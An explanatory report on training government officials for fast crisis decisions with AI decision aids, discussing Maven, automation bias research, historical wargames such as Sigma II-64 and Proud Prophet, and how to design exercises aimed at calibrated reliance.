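# Crisis training for officials who must decide quickly with automated advice

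## Who is trained, for which decisions, and with what tools

In crisis training, officials rehearse decisions that a government may have to take within minutes or hours, on incomplete information. An exercise is any organised rehearsal of this kind, from a discussion round a table to a full simulation with working screens and telephones. Armies have held exercises for their commanders for two centuries. The newer element is the decision aid, which is software that sorts, summarises or interprets information, or recommends an action, for the person who decides. Military writers call it a decision-support system (DSS).

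Ministers and heads of government have the authority to declare an emergency, retaliate against another state or wait, often without any technical background in the matter. National security staff choose which agency reports reach them and how to word the options. Military commanders move forces and pick targets within limits that politicians set. Emergency managers restore power and get hospitals supplied. In a real crisis they all work on the same problem at once, so someone can make a mistake well before anything reaches the minister.

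In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, usually because an opposing side responds to them. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads a discussion of a scenario, and what people say has little or no effect on how the scenario unfolds. In both, organisers introduce information or events, called injects, during play.

The grid exercise, an invented example, is a two-hour wargame for a ministerial crisis committee. The power has failed across a large part of the country, and a decision aid attributes the failure to a hostile state. If the committee retaliates, another team, playing the hostile state, responds. If the ministers only talked through the same blackout with a facilitator, it would be a tabletop exercise. A call at minute 40, in which an engineer blames a faulty software update, would be an inject.

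### From first report to order

The committee's decision starts to take shape before the committee meets. In the invented case the steps run like this:

1. The grid operator's control room receives thousands of alarms. Software filters them, grouping duplicates and hiding those with a low severity score, and an engineer reads perhaps thirty.
2. A second program fuses the surviving alarms with network logs, intelligence reports and public posts on a single map. Events from unrelated sources now sit side by side.
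3. A language model summarises the file on one page. "Consistent with an earlier intrusion, but also with a failed update" can come out as "probably an intrusion".
4. A forecasting model predicts how far the failure will spread and when the hospitals' generators will run out of fuel.
5. The decision aid recommends responses in ranked order, with public attribution at the top and waiting for the engineers at the bottom.
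6. The minister chooses, and officials turn the choice into orders.

Four rounds of selection come before the fifth step, which is the only one that looks like advice, and nobody on the committee saw what those rounds removed.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military use, Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the same point about targeting: the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their illustrative case, analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and requests strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in place. The revised option involves a munition with a larger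 blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the target's possible escape against the added danger to civilians.

The commander has a real decision to make and appears well equipped for it, but the candidates, the confidence levels and the harm estimate all come from the same system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people can hardly verify its output independently when time is short.

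### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared West Point cadets with members of the public, follows earlier research in dividing it into two errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the committee expels the hostile state's diplomats and the cause turns out to be the update. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when nobody asks about a second substation because its icon is green.

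Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, means rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. A minister once embarrassed by a bad forecast might dismiss a correct warning that hospital fuel will run out at midnight. Kahn and colleagues cite as an example the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

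Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. No single decision can demonstrate it. If an aid is right nine times in ten and a committee accepts all its advice, the committee will also be right nine times in ten without being able to tell when the aid is wrong, and one such error could start a war.

### Maven Smart System

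The US military's Maven Smart System is one of the best publicly documented decision aids now in use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to apply computer vision to drone footage. Palantir, a data-integration company, is the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes functions that match most of the steps in the grid exercise. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box. The platform puts these detections on one map with other intelligence; the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Language models answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that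 could carry out a strike, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that Maven now has roughly 80,000, but bases this on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense directed that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

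By then it was in a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Post went further, on the word of unnamed sources whom Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* relays: Maven, running with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ordered them by importance. (The Pentagon has since moved to remove Claude from its systems, after a dispute over terms of use.)

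The published multipliers for how much these tools speed up targeting are hard to check. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, and repeats an anonymous official's claim that language models add a further fivefold gain. It gives no baseline for either figure. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how much planning came before the war. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell the outlet how Maven had performed.

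The most cited comparison comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), describe this result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target. The assessment that CSIS quotes instead supports a hundredfold cut in staff at equal performance, which is little evidence of how long any one decision took.

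Testimony from the war itself is more modest and probably more trustworthy. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", while humans always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no system and offered no measurement. His *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (May 2026) counts over 13,500 strikes in 38 days and does not mention AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays an account that people familiar with an internal Pentagon review gave to Bloomberg. They said that staff had once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and that Maven condensed much of the work into minutes. These people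 were explaining a disaster and had no obvious reason to advertise the product. The evidence seems to support a reduction from hours to minutes for assembling a target list.

On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*; other counts differ. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the intelligence was out of date. In March, officials told the New York Times that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. But Bloomberg's sources later cited overreliance on AI, along with stale intelligence and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. They said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If that is right, it was an error of omission, because staff took the absence of a warning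 to mean that the intelligence had been checked when it had not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data", as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Elsewhere, too, faster work has not been shown to be more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation of early military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the AI reduced harm to civilians.

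Nearly all of this concerns targeting. The other systems that Kahn and colleagues describe in current wars, such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's Delta, also generate targeting recommendations or combine battlefield data. Far less is public about what a president or a minister sees, and how much of it a language model wrote. This gap matters because political leaders must judge whether more strikes lead to strategic success. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address that question, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Someone who trains ministers therefore has to rely on evidence about targeting staff, which applies less well as the decision becomes more political.

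### Games for senior decision-makers

The professional wargame began in Prussia. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, an army officer, showed the General Staff a game that he and his father had developed on accurate military maps. Players wrote orders rather than moving their own pieces. An umpire judged how the troops would carry out the orders and placed on the map only those units that both sides could see. Each player therefore commanded through an intermediary who controlled what he knew, which is a reasonable model of a minister using a decision aid. The king ordered every regiment to play. Foreign armies took an interest after Prussia defeated France in 1870–71. Many observers credited the games for the victory, but the evidence was thin because nobody could separate their effect from everything else. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois argued for dropping the cumbersome rules and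 trusting an experienced umpire, a choice that designers still debate.

Those players were officers, but the Sigma games, which the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran on Vietnam in the 1960s, brought in the people who advised the president. In Sigma II-64, held in September 1964, the American side included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; John McCone, the director of central intelligence; and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The opposing side included a deputy director of the CIA, the Army's chief of staff, and a Pentagon official who played Ho Chi Minh.

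One of the organisers' questions was whether bombing North Vietnam would weaken its support for the insurgency in the South. The American side bombed every North Vietnamese target on the game's initial list and mined Haiphong harbour, but infiltration into the South continued. Bombing did not cripple the North's economy, because its farming was largely self-sufficient and it imported much of what else it needed. By the last session the Americans were planning landings in the North and strikes on China, and were divided over nuclear weapons. The game's conclusion was that bombing would make the North more determined to resist.

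There is no sign that this changed policy. President Johnson began Operation Rolling Thunder, a campaign of gradually increasing bombing, in March 1965, less than six months after the game ended. The players did not all draw the same lesson. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, who had played on the American side, favoured a short and overwhelming air campaign, based on the precedent of the Second World War.

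Actual decision-makers played in Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game. Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist who helped design it, had told Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that senior leaders were quite unprepared for the decisions they would face in a nuclear crisis. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part in secret because Weinberger feared that an audience would distort how people played. More than 200 people played through twelve simulated days, using real war plans. When the defence of northern Germany was close to collapse, Weinberger authorised the use of 11 small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet side responded in kind. Each side used a simulated hotline to explain that its strikes were limited, but neither believed the other. The exchanges grew until they had destroyed every major German and Polish city, along with Paris and London, and killed half a billion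 people.

Historians credit this game with real influence. Afterwards the idea that a government could manage a nuclear war step by step lost favour among American policymakers, who turned their attention towards conventional forces. The link is plausible because Weinberger had played, but the evidence is mostly the order of events and later accounts. The government released only part of its own report, and not until 2012. Some accounts also tie the game to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed missile shield, although President Reagan had announced it in March 1983, before play began.

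Crisis games have been used for training and for analysis, sometimes both at once. A training game is meant to help its players decide better next time. An analytic game uses its players to produce findings about a problem for an analyst. Sigma II-64 was mostly analytic, and it produced answers to the questions about bombing that it was run to address. Proud Prophet's written objectives included both training, such as exposing players to decisions under an ambiguous threat, and analysis, such as exploring the risks of conventional escalation.

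Most published games are analytic because analysts publish their findings, whereas a ministry that trains its own officials has little reason to publish their results. A paper may show that players escalated when a machine advised it, yet offer no evidence that the game left any of them better prepared. The two purposes also require different designs. An analyst would run the grid exercise with twenty committees, give half of them the decision aid's attribution, and count how many retaliated. A trainer would run it with one committee, hold a debrief (a structured review of what the members decided and why), and then bring the same people back for a different crisis.

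## What goes wrong when officials decide fast with automated advice

A trainer needs to know which mistakes to correct before choosing a scenario, because an observer in the room could not tell whether the committee had achieved a general aim such as "better decisions under pressure". The grid committee, for example, might retaliate on a wrong attribution, overlook the substation with the green icon or dismiss a correct forecast about hospital fuel. An official who knows that the grid operator installed an update that morning might also keep quiet because the meeting is moving fast, and changing people's attitudes to software would not fix that.

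A remedy for one of these errors can make another worse. A lecture on the dangers of trusting computers won't help the minister who ignores the fuel forecast, and may encourage her to keep ignoring it. The aims of training therefore depend on which errors people actually make, and under what conditions.

### What pressure does to the search for information

Acute stress is a short-lived reaction to a threat that a person is not sure they can handle. One well-documented effect is that people examine their options less carefully before deciding. In *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), the psychologist Giora Keinan had 101 students solve multiple-choice problems on a computer, some under threat of an electric shock. There was no time limit, but the threatened students more often chose an answer before looking at all of them, and they jumped between answers instead of going through them in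 order. Students who searched this way also tended to get more problems wrong.

Time pressure has a similar effect without any threat. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden in boxes on a screen. People opened the boxes with a mouse, and the computer recorded which ones they opened and in what order. Under a moderate time limit, they worked faster and skipped some boxes. Under a severe one, they switched to comparing the gambles on one feature at a time instead of working through each gamble in turn. This can be sensible when there are only a few seconds to decide. It is riskier for a committee with a ranked list, because rank is a very convenient feature to compare.

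Working in a group may not make up for the narrowed attention of its members. James Driskell, Eduardo Salas and Joan Johnston, in *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?* (1999), found that team members under stress thought more about their own part and less about the team's, and that teams did worse when this happened. Groups can also overlook information without being under stress. Garold Stasser and William Titus, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), had groups of students choose among imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, most groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, most groups picked someone else, apparently because they talked mainly about what they all already knew. The grid committee could have the same problem, because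 everyone knows the decision aid's one-page summary but only one person may know about the update.

Most of these participants were students, and none was a senior official. People with long experience of crises may well search better under pressure than undergraduates do, but a laboratory threat is also much milder than a national emergency.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) treats it as established by earlier work that pressure makes people rely more on automated advice, but its own experiment supports this only weakly. Participants identified aircraft, received advice and could then change their answers. In the harder rounds, they changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from an AI and about 4 points more often after advice from a human analyst, so the increase was not specific to automated advice. The harder rounds allowed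 7 seconds instead of 10, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the increase could be due to the shorter time limit, the worse view or tiredness.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off only about seven minutes earlier. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft coming to attack them.

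Kahn and colleagues hold that the crew overrode a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), seems to support a weaker claim. According to a summary of the findings by the fact-checking site Snopes, every console showed the aircraft transmitting in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The signal was therefore consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. No console showed Mode II, a military mode, although the crew remembered seeing it. On this evidence, the crew misread or misremembered accurate data rather than rejecting an automated verdict of "civilian".

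The other data should also have raised doubts. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with the first statements by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and was outside the normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at between 400 and 475 miles an hour, and inside the corridor. Crowe had misinformed the public, presumably because the crew's impressions went up the chain of command before anyone had checked them against the recordings. A minister in the first hour of a crisis also has to rely on unchecked reports.

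The crew did try to check. According to Snopes, they called the aircraft four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one, and took the silence as a sign of aggression. They never tried the air traffic control frequencies, on which an airline pilot was most likely to answer. An airliner whose pilot was listening elsewhere would have been as silent as an attacker, so the lack of reply was little help in identifying the aircraft. Unlike Keinan's students, who did not look at every answer, the crew checked repeatedly, but they grew more confident from checks that could not settle the matter.

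Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can recommend or carry out an attack on them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. They add that the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed.

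Studying only the *Vincennes* would suggest teaching officers to trust their instruments, which would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot accidents also show that reliance on automation depends partly on procedure. If a unit makes the automated setting the default, the operator has to justify departing from it, with perhaps a minute to do so. A crisis committee can create the same problem by putting the decision aid's first recommendation at the top of its agenda.

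Accidents are poor evidence of how common an error is, because nobody investigates the times when a crew read its screens correctly. Researchers have therefore used experiments to estimate how often these errors happen.

### Nine thousand people identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then played ten test rounds. In most rounds, participants received a recommendation after answering, from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

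The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. The supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they did so for an AI depended on their background in the subject, which the researchers measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with some, and 16% for people with the most. The researchers interpret this to mean that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to the right amount of trust.

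A switching rate alone doesn't show how well people use automated advice, because it combines switches after right advice, which are good use of the adviser, with switches after wrong advice, which are automation bias. Someone with a deep knowledge of AI who rarely switches may be ignoring good advice. An analysis in the paper's appendix compares switches that corrected a mistake with those that introduced one, among people who had done badly in practice. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

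The middle of the curve is a concern for anyone planning a one-hour introduction to AI for ministers, because the session might take them from knowing nothing to knowing just enough to defer to its advice. The survey doesn't show that this would happen, since it compared different people at a single point in time and didn't train any of them.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, not elites in the White House. That is reasonable, but it also means that their results provide little direct evidence about those elites.

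### Does training explain the West Point result?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets did better, and the researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason. The table gives separate figures for right and wrong advice, because a low switching rate alone could mean either good judgment or stubbornness. These figures come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

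| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, counting only rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

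The cadets were clearly better than the public at resisting wrong advice. After adjustment for practice accuracy, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, the two groups' margins of error do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

The figures for right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count every failure to switch after right advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that the cadets were as averse as everyone else. The 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each, and about 45% of those came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds. The paper's calculation uses 1,592 rounds, so it seems to count participants as averse even when the AI merely agreed with an answer they already had right and they had no reason to switch.

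If the AI was right in about half of these rounds, as the design implies, a rough correction is that both groups switched after correct advice in about one round in ten. Judging by their practice scores, the cadets had probably made fewer mistakes to begin with, so switching at the same rate would mean they let the AI correct a larger share of their mistakes. If so, the cadets were better at using good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice, and the paper understates how well they did.

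None of this shows that training made the difference. The most obvious alternative explanation is skill at the task, since a cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject wrong advice without understanding algorithms. The gap in following wrong advice remains after adjusting for practice accuracy, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. But five untimed practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of its effect.

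Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had appeared. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about AI, and that the average person's knowledge had not changed much. This is convincing for the first answer in each round, but less so for the decision to accept or reject an AI's advice. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the extra three years of exposure. The groups differed in other ways too. The comparison group came from nine countries, West Point selects its students, and only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey.

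There is also some evidence that lessons about AI were not responsible. Once the researchers had allowed for the difference between the two groups, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. One would expect them to be less likely to do so if West Point's teaching of AI were responsible.

The best evidence on the other side is that the cadets responded to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The rates in this breakdown are about half the overall ones. Asking how well a system has been tested is a habit worth teaching, even though it didn't help the cadets here because the description had no bearing on accuracy.

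Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. Proving it would require testing the same cadets before and after a course, alongside similar cadets who did not take it. The experiment also did not test for errors of omission, because participants never had the chance to notice something missing from the advice.

### Soldiers who discounted the machine

Two studies with military participants produced no sign of automation bias. The larger is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. According to the abstract (reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026), the researchers built a close replica of a targeting aid in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who conducted the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on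 Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the decision aid, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information.

Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars and ethicists have repeated the claim about automation bias in targeting so often that it risks becoming accepted wisdom without evidence. He has a point, although he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. A preference for human sources is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable as the humans. Detailed information removed the gap, but that does not show that it improved decisions, because people may also become more willing to approve bad strikes when the file looks thorough.

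The Israeli result is also about individuals. Kahn and colleagues think that the Israeli army's use of Lavender, which proposed targets, reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They think early press reports that operators had only seconds to approve its targets were probably incorrect. If commanders did set those levels, the army had decided how far to rely on Lavender before any operator looked at a target. A soldier who is sceptical in an experiment may still approve many targets under such rules.

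The second experiment let participants see the scene for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers in Australia to act as gunners protecting a patrol with a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past the patrol. They could hold fire or click a mouse to shoot, and had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

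Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a detectable effect on participants' decisions, although there was room for improvement. In one series the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and participants made many more wrong decisions when it was a camera. If the researchers fitted an ordinary logit model, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that participants decided correctly in about 93% of the rifle clips but only about 29% of the camera clips, which means they shot the person with the camera in most of those clips.

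With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Its margins of error are consistent with the labels changing the odds of a right decision by a third or more. The researchers also told participants beforehand that the labels might be wrong. This warning matters to trainers because the researchers suggest it may have led some participants to ignore the labels altogether.

### Why the results differ

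Some of the disagreement between the studies is only apparent, because they measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, the Israeli team compared approvals, and the Australian team scored decisions as right or wrong. Someone can rely on a machine less than on a human officer, as participants in the Israeli study did, and still rely on it too much.

What participants could see probably explains some of the rest. The Australian trainees could see the stranger on screen and trusted their own eyes, sometimes wrongly. The people identifying aircraft had a partial view for a few seconds. The Israeli participants judged information that someone or something else had supplied about a target, and the source mattered until they received more detail. A minister in the grid exercise can inspect neither the failed substation nor the network logs, so the Israeli setting is the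 closest of the three to the minister's, and the Australian one is the furthest.

Less skilled people also seem to be swayed more by advice. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI, against 18% for people with a perfect score. Few ministers could judge from the evidence whether an intrusion or an update brought down a grid, which suggests that they will lean on advice about the cause. They may be much harder to persuade on matters where they feel competent, such as how the public will react.

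High stakes seem to have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people grew warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, and the Israeli participants were most reluctant where a strike would do the most collateral damage. In a strike decision, that reluctance means holding fire, but it could lead to deaths if the decision aid is warning that hospitals are about to lose power or that an approaching aircraft may be an airliner.

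A minister's limited skill at the technical task should increase reliance on automated advice, while the very high stakes should reduce it. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in a cabinet meeting. All four studies tested people deciding alone, so they don't show what happens when a chair announces early on that the computer is probably right. Because this literature doesn't show which error a particular committee tends to make, a trainer would do better to run a first exercise to find out.

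Extra detail completely closed the Israeli gap, but explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which found this risk when explanations are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort. The designs that worked best prompted people to verify the output independently. For the grid committee, a call to the engineers is more useful than the decision aid's explanation of its conclusion that a hostile state is responsible.

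### The aim that follows

This evidence supports calibrated reliance as the aim of training. General distrust is easier to teach and would somewhat reduce errors like those of the Patriot crews, but it also leads officials to reject good advice. Suppose, for illustration, that a decision aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and that a committee working without it would be right in 60. A committee that accepts all the advice gets 80 right. A committee trained to be suspicious, which rejects a quarter of the advice without being able to tell which quarter is bad, gets 60 right among the 75 cases where it accepts the advice and 15 among the 25 where it uses its own judgment, for a total of 75, which is fewer than it would have got right without the training. A committee that corrects half of the aid's errors and accepts all the good advice gets 90 right.

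The gain comes entirely from telling good advice from bad, so the aims should describe what people do to find out. For the grid exercise they might read:

- Before approving any retaliation, the committee asks what supports the attribution apart from the decision aid's summary, and whether those sources are independent of one another.
- Someone asks which parts of the grid the aid does not monitor, and has an engineer check at least one that it shows as normal.
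- When the aid warns about hospital fuel, the committee asks for one quick confirmation from the hospitals and sends fuel if the warning holds up.
- Before the decision, the chair asks each member for any relevant fact that is missing from the summary.

An observer with a notepad can record whether each of these happened, though scoring reliance properly takes more than a checklist. The exercise must contain good advice as well as seeded errors, which are mistakes the organisers deliberately put into the simulated aid's output. If every alarming message turns out to be false, the committee will learn to ignore them. The aid should be right for most of the two hours, as any useful aid would be, so the committee will have good reason to stop checking shortly before it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors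 with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

Officials should practise asking the questions without pressure first, because otherwise they are unlikely to think of them with ten minutes left. Stress exposure training follows the same reasoning. It explains stress and teaches ways to cope before adding pressure in steps.

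## Choosing the type of exercise and writing the scenario

The aims for the grid committee describe actions an observer can see, such as asking what supports the attribution apart from the decision aid's summary. The rest of the design should give the players a reason to take these actions and a fair chance to forget to do them. Designers can make their choices in this order: the aim, the players and their roles, the type of exercise, the clock, the moves, the injects, and the rules for consequences. If they start from an exciting scenario instead, they may discover during the exercise that nobody needed to question the decision aid.

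### The aim and the players

The British Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) advises planners to begin by asking what the exercise is for, and to put the problem into one sentence, the "master question". For the grid exercise, it could be "Will the committee look for independent evidence of the cause before it retaliates, when the decision aid sounds certain and time is short?" The planners can then check every later idea against it. A dramatic event such as a riot outside the ministry would take up ten minutes without helping to answer the question.

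Security researcher Brian Donohue told Hurley, a reporter for the trade publication IT Brew, that most people hold a tabletop exercise because they heard it was a good idea. He said they end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable outcome.

The people who would make the decision in a real crisis should play, preferably in their own jobs. If the health minister sends a deputy, the minister gets no practice. Playing somebody else also takes effort. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the future of AI, noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The opposing team is an exception because its members have to play foreigners, and they need to know how the hostile state's government works.

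Roles also determine who knows what. If the aim is for the chair to draw out facts missing from the summary, some players must hold facts that the others lack. Stasser and Titus found that their student groups talked mainly about what everyone already knew, and the committee can make that mistake only if some facts aren't shared.

### Five types of exercise

Asking what happens after the players make a decision is a more useful way to tell exercises apart than relying on their names. For example, FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency, includes an advanced tabletop exercise in which the players' decisions feed into the scenario, which makes it close to a wargame. In a plain tabletop exercise, the facilitator acknowledges the decision and moves on. Connections UK (2025), a conference of professional wargamers, defines a seminar game as one in which experts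 argue, decide and then hear a ruling on what followed. In an opposed wargame, another team decides how to respond. In a command-post exercise, staff in a control room work through messages from the organisers. Virtual reality exercises show players a simulated place through a headset.

| Type | What it can train | Cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Knowing the plan, who has authority and what to ask | Low: a facilitator and a few hours | Players describe what they would do and never have to do it |
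| Seminar game | Choosing between options and facing the result | Low to moderate: needs an umpire whom the players respect | The umpire's opinions settle everything, and the players argue with the umpire |
| Opposed wargame | Anticipating an opponent, and seeing how one's own actions look from outside | Moderate to high: a second team, umpires, more preparation | The game wanders away from the aim, or the organisers restrain the opponent to save their script |
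| Command-post exercise | Sorting many messages, passing information on, using the real equipment | Moderate: a control team and many hours of writing | Staff practise procedure, while the hard decision arrives already made |
| Virtual reality | Tasks that depend on place and movement, such as inspecting a damaged substation | High: headsets, software, technical help | Players attend to the equipment and the scenery |

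Even a tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare than to play. The sample timeline in the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice* (2024) allows eight weeks between the first planning conference and the exercise, with four working-group meetings along the way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full-scale wargame lasting several days takes from months to more than a year to plan.

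Repetition weakens a tabletop exercise. Risk Management Magazine's *4 Steps to Conduct More Valuable Simulated Exercises* (2026) warns that teams tire of running a similar exercise every year, and recommends that experienced teams move on to simulations in which they must react as they would in a real crisis. This is a practitioner's opinion, not a finding, but it is plausible because officials who have repeated the same discussion several times know which answers the facilitator wants.

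A command-post exercise suits the national security staff who decide what reaches the minister. Staff may use real equipment, but nobody in the field carries out their orders. Ready Scotland, the Scottish government's guidance site, says these exercises test information management and decision-making, among other things. It lists the cost of writing injects and limited realism among the drawbacks.

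Opposed wargames can fail expensively. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the opposing side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships, a defensible choice because thousands of real troops were waiting to play their part. But they then restricted what Van Riper could do, and he gave up his command in protest, which left the American side without an opponent who could surprise it.

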